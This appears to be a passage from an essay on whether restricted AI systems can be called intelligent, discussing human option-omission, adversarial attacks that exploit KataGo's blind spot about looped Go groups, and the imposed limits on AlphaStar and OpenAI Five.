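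Wrong actions are mostly poor solutions anyway. Someone who steals a car to catch a flight is likely to be arrested and miss it. Cushman suggests another benefit of leaving wrong actions out, since admitting that one is possible might make it tempting. Someone who doesn't see a colleague's unattended chocolate bar as something they could take has no temptation to resist. If so, leaving an option out can help a person with imperfect self-control even when considering it would take no time.

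### Actions that people find unthinkable

Some philosophers think that when a person never considers an option, such as robbing a friend, this reflects what the person values. Few people would say that they leave out such an option to save time. Panizza (2020), in *If Veganism Is Not a Choice*, argues that many vegans do not choose each day to avoid meat. They never think of meat when they plan dinner. If a host serves it to them, they can see that others can eat it but find that they cannot.

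Panizza quotes a vegetarian who, when a researcher asked about eating meat to avoid embarrassing a host, answered, "I just couldn't." Panizza points out that this person does not weigh politeness against principle, because the impossibility of eating meat removes politeness from consideration.

Bernard Williams called this a *moral incapacity*. As Panizza explains his view, the person endorses the incapacity, or would on reflection, because it fits her conception of what is good. This distinguishes it from a fear of lifts, which the sufferer may wish she didn't have. Other people can also rely on a moral incapacity more than on an ordinary decision. You can predict that a friend who couldn't betray you won't, whereas one who has only decided not to may change her mind.

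Panizza also mentions Harry Frankfurt and Raimond Gaita, who describe certain extreme actions as "unthinkable". The word is a little misleading, because a person who recoils from an action understands it well enough to recoil, so it is an option she has ruled out. The vegan who plans dinner without thinking of meat is different, because she hasn't considered the option at all.

Panizza gives an even more ordinary example. When people decide how to spend their free time, they consider a walk, a film or a visit to a friend, but not burning parked cars or making fun of homeless people. She writes that nobody normally regards this omission as "blindness or lack of imagination", or as a choice.

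She is right about what people normally say, but the examples make it easy to agree. Burning cars would not get most people anything they want, so they lose nothing by not thinking of it. We also assume that they could think of it if they had a reason to. If a woman walked past a burnt-out car and could not imagine that someone had set fire to it, we would start to wonder about her intelligence. The remark therefore supports only the conclusion that leaving a cruel act out of one's own options is no sign of a poor mind in someone who can still understand the act.

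Panizza herself asks how anyone could know that such an omission is not blindness. She answers that it can come from seeing more. People who give up animal products have usually learned something about animals or about how farms and laboratories treat them, and this understanding narrows their options. She cites research in which people who knew more about the animal industry were more likely to reject its products.

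A correlation of this kind could also arise because people who have already given up meat have more reason to read about farms. And Panizza notes that eating meat is often "not a choice" either, because many people do it without considering an alternative. So a meat eater and a vegetarian may each not think of the option that the other takes for granted. Since the omission looks the same in both, finding out whether either is missing something would require asking what they know about the omitted option and how they would respond if they knew more.

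### Plans that narrow later choices

People also stop considering options that are neither wrong nor useless, simply because they have made other plans. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of practical reasoning around this fact. In it, an intention is a commitment that limits what the agent will deliberate about later, which keeps deliberation manageable for someone with limited time and attention. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, gives the example of someone who has decided what to cook for the family at the weekend and now has to think about where to buy the ingredients, but can ignore music shops.

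Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent in 1988. The agent has beliefs, desires and a set of plans. When it generates a new option, a filter checks whether the option is compatible with the plans and by default discards it if not. The remaining options go to deliberation, where the agent compares them in detail and may form a new intention. A separate mechanism, the *filter override*, can send an incompatible option to deliberation anyway.

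Suppose you have booked a train to New York and a hotel there to see a Broadway musical, and then a favourite artist announces a concert near Washington for the same weekend. The filter would normally discard the concert because it conflicts with the trip. The override makes you consider it anyway, though you might still decide to go to New York.

The override has to use less computation than deliberation. Otherwise the agent might as well deliberate about every option every time. Cariani points out that for the same reason it cannot perfectly predict what deliberation would choose. If a quick check could always pick the winning option, deliberation would be unnecessary. So the override will sometimes reopen a question for no good reason, and sometimes it may fail to bring back an option that the agent would have preferred.

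Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. For example, the agent could check whether a concert is by a favourite artist. An agent that used this check would miss a concert by a band it had never heard of, even if it would have loved the band.

Here the designers deliberately built an artificial agent to ignore options, to help it act intelligently with limited resources. Cariani accepts that the filter has no purpose in tasks where deliberation requires few resources. But choosing a topic of conversation or finishing a half-written script requires more, and an agent that reconsidered every earlier decision at each step would get little done.

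### Useful actions that people overlook

In these cases the omission is harmless or part of a sensible policy. But people also overlook actions that are permissible, compatible with their plans and better than what they do. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) studied the tendency to improve things by adding to them when taking something away would be better.

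In one experiment, participants saw a Lego building in which a single block at one corner held up the roof above a toy figure. They had to alter the building so the roof could hold a heavy brick without collapsing onto the figure. They would earn a dollar, minus ten cents for each piece they added. The best solution was to remove the corner block and let the roof rest on the layer beneath, which cost nothing. Only 41 per cent removed the block. When the instructions also mentioned that removing pieces was free, 61 per cent did.

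The reminder not only brought the option to mind but also made clear that removing pieces was allowed. Some participants in the other group may have thought of removing pieces but assumed it was against the rules. Other experiments in the series are less open to this objection because they varied conditions that had no bearing on what was allowed. People were less likely to find a better solution by subtraction when they had only one chance to notice that adding was inefficient, or when another demand took up part of their attention.

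Like the time pressure on Phillips and Cushman's participants, mental load therefore gives people less opportunity to think, and they fall back on a narrower set of options. The Lego builders lost money because of what they overlooked, whereas someone who never thinks of sneaking onto a bus is probably no worse off. The same habit of attending first to familiar, usually worthwhile actions seems likely to produce both the costly omission and the useful one, though neither set of experiments tested this directly.

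### From overlooked options to restricted machines

Intelligent people don't consider most of their options, so a machine's failure to consider options cannot by itself show that it isn't intelligent. But that doesn't show that any particular restricted machine is intelligent. Intelligent people make spelling mistakes, but bad spelling is no evidence of intelligence, and somebody who could not learn to spell a single word would have a real deficit. The case for calling a machine intelligent has to be based on what it can do. We can cite human omissions only to answer the objection that the machine leaves options out, and only to the extent that its omissions are like ours.

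People and restricted machines may differ in which options they miss. Most of the options people overlook would not have helped them, but a restriction on a machine may rule out something it needs every day. If an option is the best one in half of all problems rather than one in 500, an agent that never considers it is not saving effort in any useful way. Comparing the agent to people then does little to defend its intelligence, because a person who never considered that option would also seem to be missing something important.

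Another difference is that people overlook options because of their own experience, while a developer may impose a machine's restrictions from outside. This seems less important. Children brought up not to consider stealing are no less intelligent because the idea came from their parents. However, a restriction that somebody else designed does not count in the machine's favour, because it is not evidence that the machine can tell what is worth considering. A chess master's attention to a few moves is impressive partly because she had to learn which moves to ignore.

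### When a prompt does not bring the option back

The most important difference may be that people can often think of the options they first missed. Many of Phillips and Cushman's participants would presumably have given different answers with a few more seconds. A remark about the price of removing pieces was enough to make some of the Lego builders consider it. The chess experts who missed a short checkmate found it after the researchers moved one bishop. In each case, there is good evidence that people had the capacity and that the conditions kept them from using it.

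A program that plans errands might never propose asking a neighbour for help. If its owner points this out, the program might start including neighbours in its plans, or explain that it won't because its owner values privacy. Neither response gives much reason to doubt its intelligence.

But suppose the program cannot understand the suggestion, even with plenty of time and a patient explanation. How much this matters depends on what else it cannot understand. Understanding why a neighbour might help requires knowing what other people want, what they can do and how they respond to requests, so the program would probably fail at many other tasks too. A program that could not understand one obscure chess opening, however, might be normal in every other respect. Testing a program on related problems would show how far the gap extends.

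Legg and Hutter's measure can reflect this difference even though it depends only on behaviour. Their sum includes environments in which a useful hint arrives partway through. Two agents that act identically without hints will get different scores there if only one can use the hint.

People cannot always recover an option either. Even after the reminder, 39 per cent of the Lego builders did not remove the block. Telling Panizza's vegetarian that eating the sausage is possible would not enable her to eat it. She understands the suggestion but would not want to be able to act on it.

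Young children are a clearer case. *Thinking about possibilities* (Redshaw and Ganea, 2022) reviews evidence that children of two or three can imagine a single possibility, but that most do not consistently prepare for two alternative outcomes until they are between four and six. Researchers disagree about why. Measurements of pupil size suggest that even 14-month-old infants can represent two incompatible possibilities at once, so younger children may have trouble with planning rather than with representing alternatives. But the infants may also represent both possibilities without being able to reason about how they are related.

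That disagreement matters for testing machines, because an agent that fails to act on an option after a prompt may still be able to represent it. The children also show that an agent can lack an important ability of this kind and be intelligent in many other ways. A three-year-old who does not prepare for two outcomes can talk, pretend and work out where a missing toy must be. We don't call her unintelligent, though we expect her to be able to do more at six.

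Adults sometimes need more than a hint too. Doctors in the early nineteenth century could have washed their hands before delivering babies, but a colleague who suggested it would have achieved little, because hardly anyone knew how infection spread. The doctors could easily represent washing their hands, but they lacked the scenario in which their own hands carried the disease. Many of Ignaz Semmelweis's colleagues were unconvinced even when he showed in the 1840s that hand-washing greatly reduced deaths on a maternity ward in Vienna.

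Nobody concludes from this that the doctors were unintelligent, so an agent's failure to respond to a hint, or even to good evidence at first, is not enough to show that it is unintelligent. But the profession did eventually learn, and an individual doctor could have learned sooner with better teaching. A machine that could never take in the idea, whatever evidence it received, would be more seriously limited than they were. It might still be highly intelligent in other domains, but one would have to test it there to find out, because ordinary human forgetfulness is too different from this limitation to serve as a precedent.

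## Superhuman Go programs that misread a position amateurs understand

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays far better than any human professional, but training left it unable to judge a kind of position that amateurs handle easily. Nobody imposed this serious limitation on it, and the limitation is in Go itself, whereas the thoughts that AlphaGo+++ was supposed to be unable to have were mostly about ethics.

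### Liberties, capture and loops

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

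White can never capture a group of black stones that encloses two separate empty points, because White would have to fill both points at once, and a lone white stone on either would be captured immediately. Players call such a group alive, and a group that its owner can no longer save dead. Telling the two apart is one of the first things a beginner learns.

A *cyclic group* is one whose stones form a closed loop, usually with some enemy stones inside. The rules treat it like any other group. Suppose Black's loop surrounds a few white stones, and White then surrounds the loop from outside. If White fills the loop's remaining liberties, Black loses the whole loop, which is often enough to lose the game. Black can usually prevent this by capturing the white stones inside in time, but KataGo in Black's position tends to play elsewhere.

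### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the weakness by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo had learned by playing itself, but the attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would not just imitate its opponent. When it searched ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies, though it had no access to the network's weights. It started with random play against weak early versions of KataGo. As it began to win, the researchers moved it on to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more.

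Without search, KataGo sometimes passed too early and ended the game while it was behind, and the first attacker learned to exploit this. The researchers added a rule against early passing and repeated the training, and the next attacker learned to win by using loops of stones. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and about one million games compared with KataGo's 57 million.

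KataGo's search adds one position at a time, and each addition is called a *visit*. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman with more than 128 visits per move. With 4,096 visits, it lost 973 of 1,000 games to the attacker. With ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games.

The attacker is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it earned a beginner's rank over more than 2,300 games on a public server. It predicted its human opponents' moves as if KataGo were playing them, which may have weakened its play, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this made much difference. Amateurs therefore beat the attacker, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals.

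Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used the same method without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo, the strongest bot on the server. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

In the games it loses to the attacker, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network judges a group by passing information from stone to stone. On a loop, the information would return to where it started, and the network would count the same liberties again and rate the loop as very safe. The network misjudges the loop even though a hand-written routine gives it liberty counts, which are some of the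 relevant information.

### Attempts to close the gap

In December 2022, Wu set a small share of KataGo's practice games, 0.08 per cent at first, to start from positions with loops. Within months the original attacker had almost stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new network, the attacker won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was Wu's, which had by then been running for well over a year. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against KataGo. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches, and Wu had suggested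 that this might be why it misjudges large loops. The new program won two of three games against professionals.

They then trained fresh attackers against each defended program.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Games the new attacker won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on loop positions | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on loop positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 4,096 | 59% |
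| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every attack in the table used a loop. The loops differed in size, position, and the stones inside them, but people found these differences subtle and could defend against all the attacks about equally well.

After the arms race, KataGo usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games when KataGo had 512 visits, and only 4 per cent when it had 4,096. But the defended program had also become weaker, losing 66 per cent of its games against the undefended KataGo.

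Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to loops. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives up two stones where a rule against repeating an earlier board position stops it from recapturing. The attacking program won 91 per cent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits. After Wu added positions from the attacker's games to KataGo's training, the attacker won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

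It is unclear whether the best current versions still have trouble with loops. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks in May 2024, and Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because it would have meant adapting their software. No later published study appears to have tested them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites the original result as an example of a leading program's vulnerability but does not repeat the attack. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat at their tasks, has agents play against a KataGo network of the design that Tseng and colleagues attacked. It allows an agent at most eight moves per game, which is too few to build a loop and surround it.

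### Moves that go unsearched and moves that a program misvalues

The move that would save the loop is legal, and no developer has barred KataGo from playing it. KataGo could still miss it, either by never examining it or by examining it and wrongly rating it as no better than the alternatives.

KataGo's search is selective, like AlphaZero's. On its own turn, it next explores the move c with the highest value of

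V(c) + α P(c) √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions it has searched after c, P(c) is the probability the network gives c, N is the number of positions searched from the current one, n(c) is the number of those that come after c, and α is a constant. If several moves have the same average value, the second term becomes about equal for all of them, and each move gets visits roughly in proportion to its probability. A move with a probability of 0.1 per cent would get about four of 4,096 visits. Since each visit adds only one position, the search could look no more than four moves down that path.

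KataGo can therefore examine the saving move and still rate it poorly. As long as the network rates the loop as safe, protecting it seems to waste a turn. The search would find the danger by following the line in which White surrounds and captures the loop, but it seldom does so because the network misjudges the positions along that line and assigns little value to White's moves.

This is closer to the woman who has forgotten the pan on her stove than to the one who never thinks of the kitchen window. KataGo's search may well have included the right move, but the program lacks the scenario that makes the move urgent.

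More search can produce the scenario, because the search applies the rules exactly and removes captured stones from its simulated board. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, found the last position in each from which it could still have won, and let it search longer.

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo ranked a winning move first |
| --- | --- |
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
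| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

The attacker in those games was an early version. The final version set deeper traps, in which the capture came about eight moves after KataGo's decisive mistake instead of about six. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five. They had picked hard positions, since a million visits had already failed in them, but the results make it unlikely that faster computers alone will solve the problem.

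These tests recorded which move KataGo ranked first, not how many visits the saving move received, so they don't show how often KataGo never examined that move. An online commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later experiments for general readers, raised a similar possibility, that the network rates the relevant moves so low that the search misses the disaster until it has made an enormous number of visits. The commenter asked for a closer study of where the network and the search go wrong.

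### A missing concept or an illusion

One could conclude that KataGo never had the concept of a living group, only rules of thumb that agree with it in the positions strong players usually reach, and that its skill was always narrower than it looked. A post about the attack is titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

Or KataGo may have the concept, and its mistake may be like an optical illusion. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. They still look unequal after you have measured them, but that doesn't mean you can't judge lengths.

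The best evidence for an illusion comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and swapped the colour of one stone, so that the loop was no longer closed. The swap changed the score by at most a point and didn't affect the best moves or which groups were alive. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently, just as moving a bishop had a large effect in the chess experiment. Inside the network, the difference was clearest in a few of the 256 channels of one layer, and training on loops altered the same channels. These results suggest a fault in one part of an otherwise good ability.

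The original attacker also sometimes beats other programs, but this does not show whether they share an illusion or lack a concept, since people share optical illusions too. Without further training, it won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero, 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo and 2.5 per cent against the vision transformer at 512 visits. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists three more programs that lose to attacks of this kind. These results rule out a quirk of one network, and the transformer's losses make convolution an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the method of training. A program that practises only against itself rarely has its mistakes punished, because its opponent makes them too.

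KataGo's recovery with more search is also ambiguous evidence of understanding. It finds the capture by playing it out, which a program with no concept of a living group could also do, just as anyone can check the two lines with a ruler, even without a good eye for length. An amateur sees that the loop is in danger without searching thousands of positions.

The comparison with an illusion fails once KataGo is trained against the attack. Someone who has learned about the arrowheads will also distrust a drawing with longer arrows or arrows of a different colour. KataGo learned to handle the loops it was trained on, but then lost to slightly different ones. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post by some of the researchers, compared this to squeezing a balloon, which only moves the bulge. If KataGo had learned why loops die, a new attacker should have needed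 a different weakness. Tseng and colleagues did find one with the gift attack, but most of their reliable attacks still used loops.

KataGo probably lacks a general concept of a living group, at least one that covers loops. Its skill at ordinary Go is still real. It beats professionals partly by judging which groups are alive, and it does this well for nearly every shape that comes up in normal play. It is fair to call KataGo superhuman on average, though not in its worst games.

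The comparison with people is slightly unfair to KataGo, because the attacker practised for a million games against an opponent that could not learn from any of them. No human player has faced such an attack, and a grandmaster who couldn't learn between games might also have exploitable habits. But a person who lost a huge loop twice in one evening would start to watch for loops, and a beginner can learn the defence from a short explanation. KataGo changes only when somebody retrains it, and months of practice on hand-picked positions taught it to handle particular loops but not the general idea. If intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills, as Chollet proposes, this slow and patchy learning is stronger evidence against KataGo's intelligence than the blind spot is.

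## StarCraft and Dota programs that played under imposed limits

KataGo's blind spot was unintended, but in 2018 and 2019 two companies deliberately limited programs that played video games, with opposite effects on what observers concluded. DeepMind restricted how often its StarCraft II program could act, which made its wins better evidence of good strategy. OpenAI's program played Dota 2 with only a fraction of the game's characters, and critics objected that winning a smaller game showed less.

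### AlphaStar's first matches

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies, and a player who loses every building loses the game. They act in real time, and each sees only what their own units can see. They choose among three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, each with its own units and strategies. DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against other versions of itself.

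In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. Every game took place on the same map, and both sides played Protoss, although TLO normally plays Zerg.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) credited the program's wins over the StarCraft players TLO and MaNa to better decisions, not to speed or the way it saw the game. The program averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days later, DeepMind added that TLO's figure looked high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that the program's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

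### Fast fighting and a view of the whole map

The averages were misleading because the players used their actions differently. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the second game against MaNa in five-second stretches. MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching his selection between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak in a battle, directing individual units with precise timing. Such control can let a smaller army beat a larger one.

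Korzekwa then looked at battles in 15 games between professionals. The players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute while fighting, and one won without exceeding 215. Against MaNa, AlphaStar never won a game with a peak much below 500. The gap is large, though the figures are rough because Korzekwa is not an expert player and judged by eye which actions belonged to a battle.

AlphaStar also received information about every visible unit on the map at once. A person sees one small area in detail and has to move a camera to look elsewhere, which takes time and attention. The program could therefore manage fights in several places more easily than a person could.

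On the day of the announcement, MaNa beat a new version of AlphaStar, which had to move a camera, in a live game. A reader of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) thought the headline should have listed separate records, 10–0 for the whole-map version and 0–1 for the camera version.

One game can't show that the camera caused the loss. DeepMind had trained the new version for only seven days, half as long as it had trained the versions that beat MaNa in December. Those versions had won 94 per cent of their training games against versions trained for about seven days, so the shorter training could explain the loss by itself. MaNa also exploited an obvious flaw in how the program managed its units. The earlier versions may have had the same flaw, and he may have needed more games to find it.

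DeepMind had evidence that the camera mattered little, because the new version ranked almost as high on the company's internal leaderboard as a version that could see the whole map. But this comparison did not test whether speed mattered.

### The version with tighter limits

DeepMind then consulted professional players about fairer conditions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2019) describes the new version and its results.

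| | Matches of December 2018 | Version in *Nature* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| View | Whole map | A camera that the program had to move |
| Limit on actions | Looser | 22 in any five seconds |
| Races | Protoss | Protoss, Terran and Zerg |
| Maps | One | Four |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Players on the public game server |
| Result | Won all ten games | Rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked players |

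The new version also took about 110 milliseconds to act on an observation. It decided in advance when to observe next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to react to a surprise.

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, StarCraft II's top league, with all three races. It was rated 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, while the professional player TLO was rated 6,334. By the publisher's formula for predicting results, the Protoss version would have won about 46 per cent of its games against him. The final ratings are based on only 30 additional games for each race, but they suggest that AlphaStar was somewhat weaker than the best professionals.

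Some of the old complaints still applied to AlphaStar. It received a list of units and their properties instead of a picture, and it did not have to use a mouse. It could select its units anywhere on the map, and it could aim more accurately than people at points outside the camera's view, though less accurately at points within it. It also had some information that people must remember or work out, such as how soon a unit could attack again.

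The cap on actions was looser than it sounds, too. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a second post accompanying the *Nature* paper, explains that one of the program's actions could combine a choice of units, an order and a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. A burst of 22 in five seconds could therefore register as 792 actions per minute, far above the rate of the professionals in battle in Korzekwa's sample. But in the games from that summer that Korzekwa looked at, the program peaked at only 380, and not in battle. Vinyals and colleagues recorded some higher peaks, though these were well below the human players' peaks.

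TLO said the program's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman, and that playing against it felt fair. He knew the limits well but was not an independent judge, because he had advised DeepMind on them and co-written the paper.

AlphaStar's odd decisions are a more serious objection to the claim that its strategy was good. Korzekwa reports that in games players believed they had played against AlphaStar, it trapped itself in its base with its own buildings and stuck to failing plans. MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses. A very good strategist would presumably make fewer mistakes of this kind, whatever its interface.

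### Why fewer actions made the claim stronger

A cap on actions can only reduce what a program can do, but it made AlphaStar's success more impressive because it made it much less likely that the program won just by acting faster than a human could.

Suppose you think a program is equally likely to have good or poor strategy. With unlimited speed, it would beat a professional 90 per cent of the time if its strategy were good and 80 per cent of the time if it were poor, because fast fighting would usually make up for bad planning. One win would then raise the probability that its strategy is good from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent, or 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8).

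Now suppose a cap reduces these chances of winning to 80 per cent with good strategy and 10 per cent with poor strategy. After one win, the probability of good strategy is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 per cent. The program wins less often, but a win is much better evidence of good strategy because the cap has removed a way of winning without it.

Someone could object that speed is itself a form of intelligence. A commenter on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argued that people can click fast enough to control single units if they know in advance where to click, but are slower in a real game because they have to work out what to do. By the same reasoning, AlphaZero would beat a person at speed chess mainly because it finds good moves faster, with hand speed making little difference.

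The commenter is probably right that the bursts required fast calculation as well as fast input. But calculating where twenty units should move in the next second is a different skill from deciding what kind of army to build or when to attack. DeepMind had claimed AlphaStar was good at both. As Korzekwa points out, we already know computers can do some things faster than we can, so the more interesting question is whether they make better decisions.

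Speed may also have kept the program from learning strategy. Vinyals and colleagues trained simplified versions on one map under different caps on how fast they could act. Lowering the cap sharply made the program much weaker, but raising it above the usual level also weakened it. They suggest that the faster versions may have spent their training refining how they fought instead of learning varied strategies.

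This is compatible with the argument that removing an action cannot raise the best achievable score. A program with a higher cap could play exactly as the slower one does, but its training did not lead it to do so. If the suggested explanation is right, a substitute can both hide the lack of an ability and reduce the pressure to acquire it.

### OpenAI Five's smaller game

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls a *hero*, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main structure in the opponents' base. OpenAI Five controlled a whole team with five copies of one neural network, which learned by playing against itself.

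In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) announced that its Dota 2 program had begun to beat amateur teams in a restricted version of the game. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes the rule changes that players objected to. Neither team could fight Roshan, a powerful monster that drops a valuable reward and often draws both teams into a decisive battle. Each player also had an invulnerable courier, whereas a team normally had to share one that the enemy could kill.

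OpenAI dropped most of these restrictions before The International, the year's biggest tournament, where the program lost both of its games in August. On 13 April 2019, a version with more training beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that two restrictions remained in that match. Players could use only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and could not use four items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI left out the items to avoid the technical work of enabling the program to control more than one unit. Berner and colleagues say they generally followed standard engineering practice by starting with a simple version and adding complexity piece by piece.

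They also did not think that beating OG proved a broad understanding of the game. From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let anyone play against the program, partly to see whether people could find a reliable way to beat it. The program won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, or 99.0 per cent if we exclude the 3,140 that the human team abandoned, some before play began. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, and Canaan and colleagues report that one team won ten in a row. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off the program's learning, so teams could repeat whatever had worked.

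### What the missing heroes would have tested

The public games tested the program against thousands of opponents, but always with the same 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Heroes' abilities combine in complicated ways, so a good plan for one team may be a poor plan for another. There are 6,188 ways to choose five heroes from 17, and about 168 million ways to choose five from 117. Many of those teams would play alike, so the loss of variety was smaller than the difference between these counts. Still, the program never faced most of the game's heroes, and its opponents could not surprise it with them.

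The effect on the evidence is the reverse of what happened with AlphaStar, because leaving out the other 100 heroes removed a test of whether the program could play well with all of them. Suppose you think it equally likely that a program can play well with all the heroes or only with the 17 allowed. If it wins 90 per cent of games with those 17 in either case, a win leaves the probability that it has the broader ability at 50 per cent. If any hero in the game could appear, it might win 80 per cent of the time with the broader ability and 10 per cent without it, so one win would raise the probability to 89 per cent.

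The objection concerns how far the wins generalise. OpenAI Five was excellent at the game it played, and a human team that accepted the same restrictions and beat OG would deserve a lot of credit. People specialise too. TLO normally plays Zerg, but DeepMind describes him as a Grandmaster-level Protoss player, so we know he can play more than one race well. OpenAI Five's matches provided no comparable evidence about the other heroes.

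Berner and colleagues estimated how hard it would be to add heroes by training several versions of the program from scratch with different numbers of heroes and comparing their early progress. Training was about 20 per cent slower with 80 heroes than with 17. They therefore expected a program with the larger set to reach a similarly high level with about 20 per cent more training.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't replace the missing test. The experiment covered only early training, and Berner and colleagues note that the slowdown could get worse later. They also measured every version's progress in games that used only the five heroes in the smallest set. The result therefore shows that practising with 80 heroes did little harm to the program's play with those five, but not how well it played the other 75.

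Another OpenAI finding suggests that additions can cause unexpected trouble. When OpenAI retrained the program from scratch, with everything in the final version of the game present from the start, a single item called Divine Rapier could set off a feedback loop that made the program play worse. Without that item, the program kept improving. OpenAI had not seen this problem in the original training, when it introduced the item later. New heroes might not have caused such a problem, but nobody could know that without trying them.

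### Restrictions that do both

The same restriction can remove both a substitute for intelligence and a test of it. OpenAI left out four Dota 2 items that involve controlling several units at once, so OpenAI Five never had to learn that part of the game. But this is also the kind of task in which AlphaStar's speed and precision gave it a large advantage over people. If OpenAI Five had mastered the items, critics might have complained that it was winning through inhuman control. OpenAI left the items out for convenience, but the effect on the evidence depends on what they would have contributed to a win.

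OpenAI Five also kept advantages that could substitute for intelligence and that AlphaStar's developers later restricted. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reports that the program instantly received information, such as health and items, that people have to check by hand. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, while a typical human visual reaction takes about 250. Canaan and colleagues cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who thought that the program interrupted spells and coordinated powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people. Cook also warned that its skill in team fights could make it look more competent at the rest of the game than it was.

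OpenAI's engineers wrote fixed rules for the order in which heroes bought items and for the use of the courier. The program was therefore not tested on deciding what to buy, and relied on human knowledge instead. Berner and colleagues believe that the program could eventually have played better without these rules. They may well be right, but they had not trained a program that way.

AlphaStar's reputation improved partly because of the cap and the camera, and partly because the *Nature* version faced a much broader test than the December version, which had played one race on one map. Both changes strengthened DeepMind's claim. The tighter limits help to rule out speed as the explanation for the program's wins, and the extra races and maps show that its strategy was not confined to a single kind of game.

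AlphaStar's later evaluation was less demanding than OpenAI Five's in one respect. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts so that opponents would treat it like any other player. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions do not directly measure how easily people could exploit the program if they played it repeatedly. Opponents who don't know they are facing AlphaStar have no reason to study its habits the way Pelrine studied KataGo's. OpenAI's public games let people study OpenAI Five, and the team that won ten in a row benefited from doing so.

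Canaan and colleagues conclude that no contest between a person and a machine can be completely fair unless the machine is essentially a flesh-and-blood human. They distinguish several kinds of fairness, including in what each side sees, how it acts and how much it has practised. Some differences between the two sides would remain under any rules. For example, AlphaStar had up to 200 years of playing time by its first matches, and it did not get tired.

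A contest doesn't have to be completely fair to support a conclusion, though. Which differences matter depends on the claim, just as weightlifting isn't unfair for favouring strong people. If an engineer wants a program to manage many machines in real time, the ability to take thousands of precise actions a minute is part of what she is looking for, and a cap would only hide it. A cap on speed is useful when the claim is that a program plans well, but a long list of banned situations is a problem.

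## Language models whose answers are blocked or whose knowledge is left out

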